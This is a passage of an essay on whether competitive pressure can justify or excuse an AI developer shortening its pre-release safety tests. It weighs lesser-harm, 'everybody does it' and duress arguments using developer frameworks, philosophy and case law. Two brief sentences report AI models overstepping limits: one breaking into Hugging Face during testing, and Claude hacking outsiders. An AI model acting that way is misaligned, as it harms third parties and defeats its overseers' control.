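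The clause allows OpenAI to adjust the safeguards it requires in that area once it has "rigorously" confirmed what the rival did, subject to three conditions. OpenAI must judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, which it defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It must acknowledge the change publicly. It must keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's and share information to support its claim that they are.

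Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause when it was new, quoting the sentence in which OpenAI said it "may adjust our requirements" after a rival's release. OpenAI's announcement listed the conditions in the next sentence. They are real constraints, and A would not have met them. B had not yet released anything when A cut its tests, and A acted because it feared losing customers, not because it had found that its own safeguards had become less useful.

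The conditions still allow safeguards to weaken slowly. Two developers could not both invoke the clause in response to each other, since each would have to remain stricter than the other. But if a third developer releases a dangerous model with hardly any safeguards, both could lower theirs to just above its level. Each might honestly find that its own change adds no meaningful risk, just as each bandit could find that the beans he took made no meaningful difference. OpenAI's leadership also has the final say on whether its own change would meaningfully increase risk.

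Rivals' conduct can also affect OpenAI's decisions even when OpenAI does not invoke the clause. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group considers the baseline risk from other companies' models, among other factors, when it decides whether a model's safeguards are good enough. The framework does not attach the three conditions to that judgement. A dangerous release by another company could therefore make OpenAI's safeguards look sufficient without OpenAI publicly announcing that it had adjusted its requirements.

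The clause was still in place in September 2026, but its future depends on how OpenAI rewrites the framework. When the company published OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* in May to meet Californian and European law, it said it would keep using the older framework alongside it. On 18 August, it announced that it was rewriting the older framework. As Constantin reported, it had found that its Astra model might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks, and another of its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during testing. Neither event had to do with rivals' safeguards. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still applied the existing framework and linked to the announcement that contains the clause. Four weeks later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* described a framework for its new training practices as still in preparation.

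Anthropic's exception for close races requires special approval but does not require Anthropic's safeguards to stay stricter than a rival's. According to Anthropic, the July version of the policy was still current on 2 December. Anthropic also gives more weight to influence, arguing that a careful company that falls behind can do less to make the others careful.

### The "race to the top"

Amodei defended that claim in October 2026, in reply to Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI. Calvin had criticised Anthropic's response to an outcry over a leaked draft AI safety bill, and asked what kind of company Anthropic was. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) sets out Calvin's nine complaints and reproduces Amodei's post.

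Four of the complaints concerned speed: a team to design Anthropic's own chips, deals for $500 billion of computing power, heavy spending on using AI to accelerate AI research, and Claude now leading 26% of AI development tasks. Two concerned Anthropic's rules: the February policy had dropped the promise to stop unilaterally, and a separate compliance framework had no binding terms on the use of models inside the company. The others concerned a comment that "you can't do safety from second place", the draft bill, which would have overridden much state law, and a letter to Congress that played down incidents in which Claude had hacked outsiders.

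Amodei replied that much of this followed from Anthropic's longstanding strategy, which he calls the "race to the top". Anthropic would raise the standard for the whole industry by showing that a company can build AI responsibly, and he wrote that this was "hugely more effective" for a company at the frontier. He listed nine decisions from the past year that he said had cost Anthropic commercially and made AI safer. They included the Mythos delay, strict biological safeguards that rivals use as a selling point against Claude, support for California's AI safety law, and a refusal to sell to companies based in China. According to Mowshowitz's summary, Amodei called the complaints about speed ordinary business and said the two rule changes were necessary for flexibility. He accepted that Anthropic could have handled the bill, the letter and the comment better.

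Mowshowitz agreed that the nine decisions had been costly, but thought that other legitimate considerations had forced Anthropic to make several of them. Even if Anthropic made every one voluntarily, the list mainly shows that it will give up money for safety. The lesser-harm argument depends on whether the total risk is lower with Anthropic at the frontier than it would have been if Anthropic had moved more slowly, and nobody has measured that difference.

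In November, Amodei explained how one company's good practice can spread. When recruits join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he wrote, those companies become much more interested in the practice. This is his own testimony about a process outsiders can hardly observe, but some critics accept part of his account. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026), a long pseudonymous attack on the strategy, concedes that Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices.

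Amodei also admitted in November that being ahead speeds up the whole field. In a footnote, he corrected what he called a common assumption, writing that the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that is not leading, though less powerfully. Both points weaken the case for staying in front whatever the harm. The comment about second place was therefore too strong. A developer that slips back loses only part of its influence, and it would have to weigh that loss against the harm it does by rushing.

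Weaker safeguards are also hard to reconcile with the race to the top, because other companies copy what Anthropic does well, and its recruits can praise only practices that it still has. If A cuts its tests to stay influential, its rivals learn that even the careful company cuts its tests. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers thought that Anthropic's February retreat had had an effect of this kind. Like Amodei, they were judging influence without figures. But that influence matters a great deal, because in the calculation above a rise of one unit in B's rate was enough to defeat the case for rushing.

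The strategy supports a weaker measure only when that measure is needed to stay near the front and reduces safety less than losing influence would. It justifies building frontier models at all better than it justifies testing one of them for only two weeks.

### When the argument succeeds or fails

Suppose A can show that 40 million users would have left for good, that B's model was much more dangerous, that B would not have reacted to A's haste, and that no third option was better. Then the early release was right, and A has done no wrong to excuse. A can still argue that the release was right and that A deserves leniency if it was not, but at most one of these claims can succeed for the same release. The justification also holds only while those facts remain true. If B announced a two-month delay the day before A's release, A would have to go back to testing.

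Suppose instead that A's managers honestly expected 40 million users to leave, but only 15 million would have. Waiting would have led to 295 units of harm, and rushing led to 350. The release was wrong, but the managers were trying to reduce harm, which makes it harder to infer that they cared too little about the people they put at risk. They may deserve no blame at all if they took proper care over the estimate, but if they were careless, their good faith at most reduces the blame.

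A valid argument can still lead people badly wrong if its facts are mistaken. Green gives the example of the Jewish councils in German-occupied Europe, whose members often argued that cooperating with the occupiers would prevent something worse. Green finds the moral logic valid but says the argument usually proved factually mistaken. The councils faced mass murder and had few ways to learn what the occupiers intended. A's managers had six more weeks to learn about their own model, and they stood to gain if the argument favoured release, so they had reason to distrust their estimate.

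Managers who believed the lesser-harm argument in good faith would have written down their estimate before the release, shown it to someone with no stake in the answer, and been ready to finish the tests if the estimate had come out the other way. If they thought only of market share and found the argument after the accident, it could still justify the release. But if the facts about harm turn out to be against them, they cannot claim an honest mistake, because they had not considered the argument when they decided to release.

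## The claim that everybody does it

Suppose A's managers look beyond B and find that eight of A's ten main rivals now release new models after about two weeks of testing, whatever they promised in their frameworks. When the injured people complain, A replies that everybody does it.

A may be citing common practice as evidence that short tests are safe, or that the industry has adopted a new rule. It may be complaining that critics have singled it out. It may also be arguing that common practice made the release right, or admitting that the release was wrong and asking for less blame.

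### Evidence, convention and complaint

If everybody uses short tests and nobody has had a serious accident, that is some evidence that short tests are safe, but it is weaker than it seems. Suppose developers have made twenty releases this way without a serious accident. If each release carried an independent one-in-ten chance of such an accident, there would still be a 12% chance of getting through all twenty safely (0.9^20 ≈ 0.12). So a clean record of that length can't rule out a very high risk. It is even weaker evidence about a model that can do things the earlier twenty could not.

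What other people do can change whether an act is wrong. *The Fair Share Theory of Conventional Normativity* (Lovett, 2025) gives the example of bus stops. Londoners queue when a bus can't take everyone, so it is wrong to push in. In Rome the quickest passengers get on, and there is no queue to jump, because a queue exists only while people keep to it. But developers test models because an untested model may hurt someone, and that reason would remain if every developer stopped testing. A convention could settle smaller matters, such as the format in which companies publish their results.

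If a regulator fined A and ignored the eight rivals, A could fairly object to the unequal treatment. But the objection would be just as good if A had plainly done wrong, and the regulator could answer it by fining the rivals too.

### Green's five conditions

*When is “Everyone's Doing It” A Moral Justification?* takes up the bolder claim that common practice can make it right to join in. These are the five conditions:

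1. Refusing to join in would cause serious loss that the person can't avoid.
2. Joining in would not cause significantly greater harm to others.
3. Joining in would not encourage others to do the same.
4. Refusing would not discourage others from doing it.
5. Refusing would lead to something worse, for example because someone else would act more harmfully.

Green calls the conditions prima facie, so other considerations may still defeat a justification based on them. Green also applies a publicity requirement, judging encouragement and discouragement as if everyone knew that the conduct was allowed.

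A's loss would have to be serious and unavoidable. In Green's example, refusing to join in brings hardship, and the person can't escape it without either joining in or going out of business. A six-week delay would seldom put a company with 50 million users out of business. Green finds a similar idea in Thomas Hobbes, who thought that people need not keep moral rules that nobody else keeps if doing so would ruin them. This comparison is relevant to Joseph Heath's essay on the same phrase. Green adds that managers may have a duty to join in if refusing would harm people in their care. A's managers do have duties to their staff, but someone who loses a job at a leading AI company can usually find another, and employing many people doesn't entitle A to endanger strangers.

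The limit on harm to others is much harder to meet. Suppose waiting would cost A $200 million, and the missing tests might have caught a fault that could do $500 billion of damage, which would count as severe harm under OpenAI's framework. The expected damage is greater than A's loss if skipping the tests adds more than a 1-in-2,500 chance of that accident ($200 million divided by $500 billion). Even if expected harm counted as "significantly greater" only when it exceeded ten times A's loss, the added chance could be no more than 1 in 250. A would have to show that the risk was below that level without running the six weeks of tests that might have measured it.

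These sums also leave out who bears the harm. A's investors chose to put money into the company and stood to share its profits, but the people its model injured did neither. A cannot lose more than it owns, but it could cause far more damage than that, and its victims would then go uncompensated. Green notes that Marcus Singer, an earlier writer on the subject, recognised a similar restraint on physical violence where nobody's life is at stake. Competition threatens A's business rather than anyone's life, while A's shorter tests may put lives at risk.

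A could come closer to meeting this condition if it exposed only people who had agreed to the risk. It might release the model to a few business customers who know which tests are missing and use it where a fault can't affect anyone else. But its actual release injured people who had no part in the decision.

The conditions about influence seem easier to meet. If eight of ten rivals already cut their tests, A's early release will encourage few of them, and waiting may discourage none. But the publicity requirement means A must defend a general rule, such as "a developer may shorten its tests once enough of its rivals have". Imagine ten developers who follow this rule but disagree about how many is enough. The first shortens its tests regardless of the others. The second does so once one other has, the third once two have, and so on up to the tenth, which waits for nine. All ten end up with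 short tests, although nine would have kept the long ones if their rivals had. If the second developer had instead waited for two others, only the first would have shortened its tests.

So a developer that moves early can start such a chain, or stop it by refusing to join. One that moves last may have no effect, but only because the others have already moved. A developer often can't tell how close its rivals are to moving. Developer A knows what eight of them have done, but not whether the other two are waiting to see what it does.

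Whether refusing would lead to something worse depends on the same facts as the lesser-harm argument. Even if it would, Green does not treat this condition as sufficient, so A would still have to meet the conditions about influence.

A doesn't have a good case under all five conditions. A developer that did would be close to ruin and would have shortened its tests only after the practice was already established. Its shorter tests would prevent something worse and would mostly endanger people who had agreed to the risk.

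### What the conditions would justify

It is also unclear what a developer would show by meeting all five. In a note, Green defines a justified act as one for which the person "does not merit blame or punishment". An act is merely excusable if people regard it as impermissible but, for a reason such as ignorance, withhold blame that the person deserves.

Green's definition makes justification and excuse hard to tell apart. Jill, who poisoned Mary's tea because the bag said "sugar", doesn't seem to deserve any blame, so by Green's definition she was justified. To call the act excusable, we would have to say that Jill deserves blame but that we should withhold it. Silver and Garofalo would accept that description, but Fletcher would not. If Fletcher is right, a developer that met Green's definition might have shown only that nobody should blame it, and the people it injured still wouldn't know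 whether it had owed them the missing tests. The condition about the agent's own loss is especially ambiguous, since great personal loss is a typical reason for excusing someone.

*Green and Everybody's Doing It* (1991), Richard De George's criticism of Green's article, begins with the ordinary view that saying "everybody's doing it" does not justify an otherwise immoral act. Children try the phrase on their parents without success, and businesspeople use it to defend paying bribes in a country where everyone else does. De George contrasts them with Abraham, who asked God to spare Sodom and Gomorrah if ten just men lived there but did not argue that people became just by behaving like their neighbours.

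This is a good objection to the phrase on its own, but Green requires more than a practice being common. Other people's conduct can change what happens if someone refuses to join in, and that can change what is right. The justification is then the outcome, and the number of people who behave this way matters only as far as it affects that outcome. A developer with one ruthless rival might meet Green's conditions more easily than a developer with nine mildly careless ones.

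*Everyone's Doing It* (Green, 1991), a reply to De George, cites another article by Green that reads Kant's categorical imperative as a "legislative" metaphor. That reading fits the publicity requirement, under which a person who wants to join in must be willing to let everyone else do the same. Under this requirement, A would have to defend a rule for all developers, including the most careless.

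Holley (1997), in *Breaking the Rules When Others Do*, considers three ways to defend breaking a rule that others break. One is self-defence, which Holley rejects because it would have to become a cumbersome weighing of harms. A's case shows the difficulty, because people who defend themselves normally act against their attacker, whereas A's shorter tests endanger bystanders.

Another defence is that keeping the rule demands too great a sacrifice. Holley thinks this defence needs an account of which sacrifices matter morally, and warns against basing that account on adding up the consequences of each separate act. One possible reason for the warning is that each developer in the chain of ten may find that its own decision makes little difference.

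Holley proposes instead that other people's behaviour can help show which rule actually operates in a particular setting. On this account, A could deny that the eight-week standard in its framework applied, arguing that the industry's real rule is two weeks. This argument would be more convincing if the companies had announced the two-week rule and the public had accepted it. If they still publish frameworks that promise eight weeks, they want people to rely on the longer period, and they can't fairly call it obsolete when someone is hurt.

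### When the law requires the tests

This argument is weaker if the law requires the tests. In *Breaking the Law Under Competitive Pressure*, Hughes asks whether a business must obey a costly law when its competitors break it. He imagines firms that make identical widgets and compete only on price. A certain tax costs each firm more than its profit margin. One large firm stops paying it and cuts its price by more than the others' margins. An honest firm might sue, lobby for stricter enforcement, organise a boycott or cut other costs. If none of these works, it will probably fail unless it evades the tax too.

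Hughes argues that many theories of the duty to obey the law give the honest firm no clear answer. Under the fair-play theory, people who benefit from a shared scheme should bear their part of its burdens, as subway passengers should pay their fares. But when rivals cheat, the honest firm must either suffer unfairness or add to it, and the theory does not establish which is worse. In other theories, competing moral reasons can outweigh the duty, and unfairness to the firm might be such a reason.

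Hughes's own argument draws on Kant and has two premises. First, the law creates most, perhaps all, of the rights to money and property that businesses rely on. Second, people should not act on a principle if endorsing others acting on it would defeat their own purposes. Suppose the honest firm decides to evade the tax, on the principle that people may break property rules to avoid being victims of unfairness. The public is a victim of the firm's tax evasion, so shoppers could steal from the firm on the same principle. The firm can't endorse that, because it needs others to respect its property. It must therefore pay the tax, even if doing so puts it out of business. Hughes says the same of overtime pay laws and other laws that settle who is entitled to which resources.

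Hughes argues that the firm can't excuse itself by saying it respects only just rules. Reasonable people disagree about which rules are just, so the firm's own property would be insecure if everyone obeyed only the rules they agreed with. The duty therefore covers any such law that people could reasonably regard as just. Weak enforcement doesn't make a law unjust either, since full enforcement may be impossible or require intrusive policing. The competitors who break the law are to blame for the unfairness.

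Hughes extends the argument to safety. Everyone needs to know what precautions they can expect from others, and general moral principles are often too vague to settle this. Safety regulations and tort law, which lets people sue for injuries, make the requirements clear. Hughes concludes that businesses must respect both, even under competitive pressure.

For an AI developer, this would cover the general legal duty to take reasonable care not to injure people, and any statute that required particular tests before release, safeguards against help with weapons, or prompt reports of serious accidents. Hughes applies the argument to contracts as well, so if A had signed a contract promising a hospital eight weeks of tests, it would have to do them. The argument covers A's voluntary framework only where a law or contract requires A to follow it. A may still have a moral duty to keep its public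 promise, but that needs a separate argument.

Hughes says nobody has to obey such a law at the cost of their life or their children's lives, unless a natural moral duty requires it. His example is domestic workers who have no other possible livelihood and whose wages, even untaxed, barely keep them alive. An AI company's failure would not normally put its staff or investors in that position.

Another exception covers laws that a custom has replaced. Ranchers in Shasta County, California, followed local customs about fences instead of state law, and Hughes thinks they were right to. He also cites a 1977 account of Italian tax authorities, who expected firms to underreport their profits by 30 to 70 percent and treated the tax return as an opening offer. A custom replaces a law only if the wider community accepts the custom. If eight of ten developers skipped a legally required test while the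 public still expected them to run it, the law would still bind A.

Hughes is more lenient about laws that are useful but not essential. Suppose one removal company breaks one-hour parking limits to make faster and cheaper deliveries. Its competitors may do the same to protect their position, because their business needs parking but not the fairest and most efficient parking. A rule that all developers file their test results in the same format might be similar if it only saved a regulator some time. A could perhaps ignore the format when its rivals did, but it would still have to run the tests.

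The argument is less secure for safety than for property. A firm that evades tax while insisting on its own property rights is plainly inconsistent, but a developer could consistently prefer lower safety requirements for everyone. It can't consistently choose its own level of precaution while expecting airlines and drug companies to keep to the legal one. If A thinks the law demands too much, it can argue for a change, but it must run the required tests in the meantime.

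### How courts treat common practice

Courts have had to decide whether a whole industry can be careless. In March 1928, two tugs were towing coal barges from Norfolk, Virginia, to New York when a gale sank one barge from each tow. The evening before, the weather bureau had broadcast a warning of stronger winds. Neither tug received it, because the only radios on board were the masters' own and were not working. Four other tows had taken shelter after a milder forecast that morning.

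In *The Tj Hooper*, Hand (1932) held for a US federal appeals court that it was no defence that most coastal tug companies did not supply radios. He wrote that reasonable prudence is usually the same as common prudence, but "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices, and some precautions are "so imperative that even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission". Hand was deciding whether the tugs had met the required standard, so he used "excuse" more loosely than philosophers do.

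The tug companies had no settled custom of doing without radios. One line supplied them and the rest left it to their crews, and Hand concluded that the one line was right to think them necessary. His remark about universal disregard therefore went further than the case required. He also stressed that a radio was cheap and reasonably reliable.

American courts still cite the opinion. Several cases listed in Go Syfert's *The Tj Hooper* treat industry custom as evidence of reasonable care but not as proof. One of them refers to a 1974 Washington State decision about eye doctors, who did not routinely test patients under 40 for glaucoma. The court held that it could find doctors negligent even though they had followed the profession's normal practice. Another court warned in 1996 against finding that a whole industry had lagged without good reason.

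A is in a worse position than the tug companies in one respect, because two of its rivals still test for eight weeks and its own framework called for eight, so it can hardly say that nobody thought the longer tests necessary. But six more weeks of testing cost far more than a radio, and A could argue that the benefit did not justify the expense. That argument would rely on the costs and risks of the tests, and the habits of A's rivals would add little to it.

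The criminal trial of Tom Hayes in London raised a similar question about honesty. Hayes traded financial contracts whose value depended on LIBOR, a benchmark interest rate calculated by averaging figures that a panel of banks submitted each day. Each bank was supposed to submit the rate at which it thought it could borrow. Hayes asked people at his own and other banks to arrange higher or lower figures to suit his trades. During the financial crisis, some banks had a competitive reason to give low figures, because a bank that admitted to higher borrowing costs than its rivals would appear to be in trouble.

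Hayes argued that his conduct was common practice and that his employers encouraged it. In 2015 the trial judge, Cooke, told the jury to apply the standards of reasonable and honest people, not those of the market, "even if many or even all regarded it as acceptable". That direction appears in the annex to the later judgment by Leggatt (2025), in *R (Respondent) v Hayes (Appellant); R (Respondent) v Palombo (Appellant)*. Cooke also told the jury to decide whether Hayes must have realised that ordinary people would regard his conduct as dishonest, and let them decide whether common practice was relevant to that question.

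The jury convicted Hayes of conspiracy to defraud, and he was sentenced to 14 years, later reduced to 11. In July 2025 the UK Supreme Court quashed his conviction and that of another trader, Carlo Palombo. Hayes's defence was that he had asked only for figures within the range that a bank could genuinely believe. Cooke had told the jury that, as a matter of law, a figure was not genuine if the bank had considered its trading advantage at all. Leggatt held that whether someone genuinely held an opinion was a question of fact for the jury, and that Cooke had in effect taken Hayes's defence away from them. He added that there was "ample evidence" on which a properly directed jury could have convicted either man. According to the law firm HSF Kramer, prosecutors will not seek a retrial, so the case leaves no finding that Hayes was guilty. But Cooke's direction about market standards was not among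 the grounds for quashing the conviction, and the case gives no support to the idea that a market sets its own standard of honesty.

English law no longer requires a defendant to have realised that others would think the conduct dishonest. In *Ivey v Genting* (2017), the UK Supreme Court held that a court must establish what the person actually knew or believed about the facts, and then judge the conduct by the standards of ordinary decent people. Common practice may still help to show what someone believed. If A announced that it had "fully tested" a model after two weeks, evidence that everyone in the industry uses the phrase that way could suggest that A expected readers to understand it. But A's managers would have trouble claiming this if their published framework promised eight weeks.

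### What prevalence can show about blame

Even if common practice doesn't make the release right, it may affect how much blame A deserves. An engineer who has worked only at companies with two-week tests may not realise that two weeks is too short. If that ignorance is reasonable, it can excuse the engineer. A's managers don't have this excuse, because they had promised eight weeks and knew why.

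Common practice may also make it harder to infer that someone was unusually callous. *Moral Mediocrity* (Schwitzgebel, 2018) describes evidence that people are influenced by what others do. Hotel guests were substantially more likely to reuse their towels when told that 75% of guests in the same room had done so. Telling park visitors that many others had taken wood may have increased theft. Managers who cut tests because everyone else did may therefore care about strangers as much as most people in their position do, though that may be too little. Gardner would compare A's managers with the standard their role demands, which could be well above the industry average.

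The blame should also be even-handed. B is in no position to condemn A for a two-week test, and a critic who attacks A while ignoring eight similar companies may be unfair to A. But the injured people have done nothing comparable, and they may blame A without first complaining about every other developer.

Finally, a common practice can be evidence of competitive pressure. If eight companies with different managers and owners all shorten their tests, they may be under strong market pressure, and A's managers may be no worse than anyone else's. But the companies could also be copying one another, or they may all have noticed that short tests are profitable. One way to find out is to look at the two rivals that kept testing for eight weeks. If their finances were similar to A's and they lost only a few customers, A could probably have waited too.

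## Duress and its application to an AI developer

Common practice can help show that A was under pressure, but A would still have to explain why pressure should reduce its blame. In criminal law, duress is a long-standing defence for someone who does wrong because of a threat that a person of reasonable firmness would not have resisted. Finkelstein gives the examples of a taxi driver forced by an armed passenger to drive to a bank robbery, and a man who smuggled cocaine in his stomach after threats to kill him and his family.

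### The elements of the defence

The American Law Institute published the Model Penal Code in 1962 as a guide for states reforming their criminal law. Open Casebook's *Appendix* reprints the Code's section on duress. Under section 2.09(1), defendants have a defence if someone used or threatened unlawful force against them or another person to coerce them into committing the offence, and a person of reasonable firmness in their situation "would have been unable to resist".

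English judges developed their version case by case. In 1981 the Court of Appeal heard from a man who said that threats had made him take part in a killing. Its decision, *Regina v Graham (Paul)*, set out two questions for juries:

1. Did the defendant act because he reasonably believed, from what the other person had said or done, that he had good cause to fear death or serious injury?
2. If so, has the prosecution proved that a sober person of reasonable firmness, sharing his characteristics, would not have responded in the same way?

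The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, confirmed in *Regina Respondent and Howe Appellant* (1987), or *R v Howe*, that the test for duress is objective. It also refused the defence to anyone who commits murder or helps someone else commit it. The English column below follows the Crown Prosecution Service's guidance for prosecutors, *Defences* (2018).

| Element | Model Penal Code | English law |
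|---|---|---|
| Kind of threat | Unlawful force by a person | Force by a person, or danger from the situation |
| Seriousness | No fixed minimum | Death or serious injury |
| Immediacy | No separate rule | Harm expected at once or almost at once |
| Way out | No separate rule | No reasonable chance to escape or get help |
| Firmness | A reasonably firm person could not have resisted | A sober, reasonably firm person might have given in |
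| Excluded crimes | None | Murder, attempted murder, and treason involving the sovereign's death |

English judges apply these limits strictly. A threat of serious psychological injury is not enough. In most cases the only characteristics that count are the defendant's age and sex, so defendants can't usually argue that they give in to pressure more easily than other people. One man lost the defence because he could have gone to the police at any time over two and a half years.

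*R v Hasan (Aytach)* (2005) shows how the elements of duress work together. Hasan had worked as a driver for a woman who ran an escort agency. He said her boyfriend, who had boasted of three recent murders, ambushed him outside his home and threatened to harm him and his family unless he burgled a particular house. An accomplice drove him there and waited nearby. The trial judge told the jury to consider whether Hasan genuinely believed the threat, whether a reasonable person of his age and background would have given in, whether he could have avoided the burglary without harm to his family, and whether he had knowingly exposed himself to such threats. The jury convicted him.

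When the case reached the House of Lords, Lord Bingham said that defendants who do not expect the harm to follow almost immediately can usually go to the police or avoid the crime in some other way. Finkelstein similarly argues that immediacy matters mainly as evidence that the threat caused the crime and that the defendant had no time to find a way out. If that is the reason for the rule, a distant threat could sometimes be enough. New Jersey's highest court accepted this in the case of a chiropractor who said a gangster had threatened him into making false insurance claims. According to LexPlug's summary of *State v. Toscano*, the court dropped the old "gun at the head" standard because it did not cover cases where police help was unrealistic or long pressure wore people down.

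### Danger from the situation

Duress of circumstances is the same defence, except that the danger comes from the situation and not from someone demanding that the defendant commit the offence. In *R v Conway* (1989), a driver was sitting in his car with a passenger who had recently escaped a shooting. When two plainclothes police officers ran towards the car, Conway thought they had come to kill his passenger and drove off recklessly. Nobody had told him to drive that way, but the Court of Appeal held that he could have a defence if he had done so to avoid death or serious injury to himself or someone else. English courts now apply the two questions from *Graham* to such cases, with the situation in place of the threat.

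Duress of circumstances is close to necessity, the claim that breaking the law was the only way to prevent something worse. CPS guidance quotes a Lord Chief Justice who said that English courts have largely treated the two as the same. In principle they differ, because necessity can make an act right, as when someone breaks into a cabin to save a stranded hiker. Duress of circumstances depends on whether a reasonable person would have given way, even if giving way was wrong.

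In *R v Dudley and Stephens* (1884), Lord Coleridge held that necessity was no defence to murder. The defendants' yacht had sunk in the South Atlantic, leaving them in an open boat with another sailor and a 17-year-old cabin boy. After almost three weeks, Dudley and Stephens killed the boy, who was already very ill, and all three men ate from his body. A ship rescued them four days later. Lord Coleridge asked who could judge whose life was worth most, and admitted that judges must often set standards they could not meet themselves. The court sentenced Dudley and Stephens to death, but the Crown reduced the sentence to six months in prison.

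### Excuse, justification or something else

Joshua Dressler's textbook *Understanding Criminal Law* (2022) treats duress as an excuse. Dressler says that people under duress normally intend their crimes, because they hope to avoid the threatened harm by committing them. The argument for excusing them must therefore be about what they deserve or what punishment could achieve. Hobbes argued that punishment can't deter people from saving their own lives, because they would rather be executed later than die now. The Victorian judge James Fitzjames Stephen replied that the law should forbid a crime most clearly when the temptation to commit it is strongest. He also feared that gangs could give their members immunity by threatening them.

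In a passage that Dressler quotes, the Model Penal Code's commentary gives a moral reason for the duress defence, which is that it is "hypocritical" to hold people to a standard that judges would not affirm they should and could meet themselves. Lord Coleridge had accepted such a standard in 1884. The commentary's view is fairer to the defendant, but it makes the defence depend on an honest answer about what the rest of us would do. Most judges could honestly say that they would accept a bad year of business rather than endanger strangers.

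Other scholars think duress is a justification. Peter Westen and James Mangiafico defended that view in 2003, and Huigens (2004) argued against it in *Duress Is Not a Justification*. Wayne LaFave and Austin Scott, whose textbook Finkelstein quotes, reasoned that society is better off if someone under threat commits a minor crime than if that person suffers a greater harm. Hurd (2018) points out that people under duress look more like people who act in self-defence than like people who plead insanity or a mistake, because they are competent adults who make a hard choice.

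The comparison with self-defence is good, but it doesn't show that giving in to a threat is right. Suppose a gangster threatens to cripple a driver unless the driver helps with a robbery in which two guards will be crippled. The robbery does more harm than a refusal would, yet a jury might think that a reasonably firm person would have given in. The Model Penal Code separates the question of whether someone chose the lesser evil from the question of whether a reasonably firm person would have given in. Section 3.02 covers the first, and section 2.09(4) lets someone under threat rely on it too. A's lesser-harm argument belongs under section 3.02, and duress can help A only if that argument fails.

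Finkelstein proposes a third account, in which people under duress act from traits that we approve of, such as loyalty and prudence. A parent who robs a shop to save a child held hostage does wrong, but out of a love that we want parents to have. Agule argues similarly in *Distinctive Duress* that people have limited attention, so a good parent or friend notices some people's needs more readily than others'. That makes them better parents and friends but sometimes leads them to do wrong.

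Agule's main example is Abra, who wants to move her children to a country with better opportunities. After several weeks' thought, she submits false papers and jumps the visa queue ahead of families with the same needs. Agule thinks she acted wrongly but should have a defence, because her error came from being a good mother. A's managers might say they were thinking of their staff in the same way.

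The comparison doesn't help the people who run a frontier laboratory much. We want parents to care most about their own children, but we need laboratory leaders to be especially alert to the dangers their models pose to strangers. Abra's case is also debatable, as Agule accepts. Abra had weeks to think about the other families, and it is natural to tell her that their children mattered too.

Decades of debate have not settled whether duress is a justification or an excuse. Carter (2025), in *Decoding the Controversy Over Battered Woman Syndrome Evidence and Duress*, reports that legal codes still differ on the question. The excuse view best fits A's plea, because A's managers want leniency even if waiting would have been safer for everyone.

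### Giving in with a clear head

People can act under duress without panicking. Rosen's *Culpability and Duress* discusses a real case in which a soldier took part in the massacre of civilian prisoners because others would have shot him if he refused. Rosen concentrates on people who know what they are doing and choose it freely. He argues that such a person may have acted wrongly and still not deserve blame, because the act does not show that they cared too little about morality. Rosen thinks even a thoroughly decent person will not always be moved to do what they know they ought to do. Agule explains the idea by saying that we expect basic decency from one another, not a perfect commitment to morality.

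On Rosen's view, it would not matter that A's managers were calm. A great deal depends on how much A stood to lose, as it does on Silver and Garofalo's theory. A decent restaurant owner who suspects the fish has gone off throws it away and loses the evening's takings, even if the restaurant next door keeps serving.

In *Culpability, Excuse, and the Ill Will Condition*, a reply to Rosen, Baron accepts that we may rightly excuse some clear-headed people who give in to threats, but questions whether we excuse them because they showed enough concern for others. Agule notes that negligence is one difficulty for Rosen's explanation. An engineer who forgets to run an important test may be to blame without bearing anyone ill will. If Baron is right, A's managers can't escape blame just by showing that they cared about the public. They would also have to show that nobody could reasonably have expected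 them to wait.

### Developer A in court

Duress is a defence to a crime, and cutting a voluntary testing programme is not usually a crime. So suppose a statute made it a crime to release a frontier model without eight weeks of testing, and prosecutors in England charged A's managers.

The managers would struggle to identify a threat, because B announced nothing to them and demanded nothing. In an English case from 1994, a man named Cole robbed several building societies because a loan shark had threatened him and his girlfriend with serious violence unless he repaid a debt. The Court of Appeal refused him the defence because the loan shark had told him to pay but had never told him to rob anyone. B did even less than the loan shark, so A's managers would have to rely on duress of circumstances, which does not require a demand.

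Their defence would then fail because the harm they feared was not serious enough. They feared losing customers, investors and staff, not death or serious injury. The Code would not help them either. It sets no minimum level of harm, but it requires unlawful force against a person, and B used none. Lawyers deal with economic threats mainly through other doctrines.

Immediacy is a problem too. A's losses would have built up over months, while Conway had seconds. After the managers decided to shorten the tests, they still had two weeks of testing to change their minds. A had no equivalent of the police to call, since B may not have broken any law, but the managers could have used that time to arrange a limited release.

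Whether the managers were firm enough is less clear. They could point to the eight rivals who also gave way, but a jury could follow Hand's reasoning about the tugs and find that all of them fell short.

The list of excluded crimes would not prevent the managers from pleading duress, since they did not mean to kill anyone. The reasoning in *Howe* still counts against them. The judges there expected people to risk their own lives rather than take an innocent one, whereas A's managers were in no physical danger and moved a risk onto strangers, though exposing strangers to a possible accident is far less grave than deliberately killing them. The defence would still fail, if only because the threat to the managers was not serious enough.

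### A firm three months from closure

The comparison with duress is closer for a company in worse trouble. Imagine a smaller developer, D, with three months of money left. A rival has released a similar model after two weeks of testing, and D's customers are leaving. If D tests for eight weeks, it will run out of money before the new model earns anything. D has asked its investors for more time, tried to sell itself and offered a limited release, without success. It has also complained to the government, but no regulator has the power to make the rival test for longer.

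D's managers are still not facing death or injury, so they would have no defence in an English court. In other respects they resemble people under duress. The loss they fear is imminent and nearly total, and they have tried the alternatives. The reasoning in *Toscano* also favours them, because the judges recognised that it is sometimes unrealistic to expect help from the authorities. The managers may lose their savings and years of work, and their staff may lose their jobs. It would be harsh to say that anyone who gave way in that position must be indifferent to other people.

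Hobbes argues that the threat of punishment can't outweigh the fear of immediate death. But closure is much less serious than death, and a large fine or a prison sentence could easily outweigh the fear of losing a business. Laws against skipping tests could therefore deter D, even if its managers deserve some sympathy.

### Whether moral limits match the legal ones

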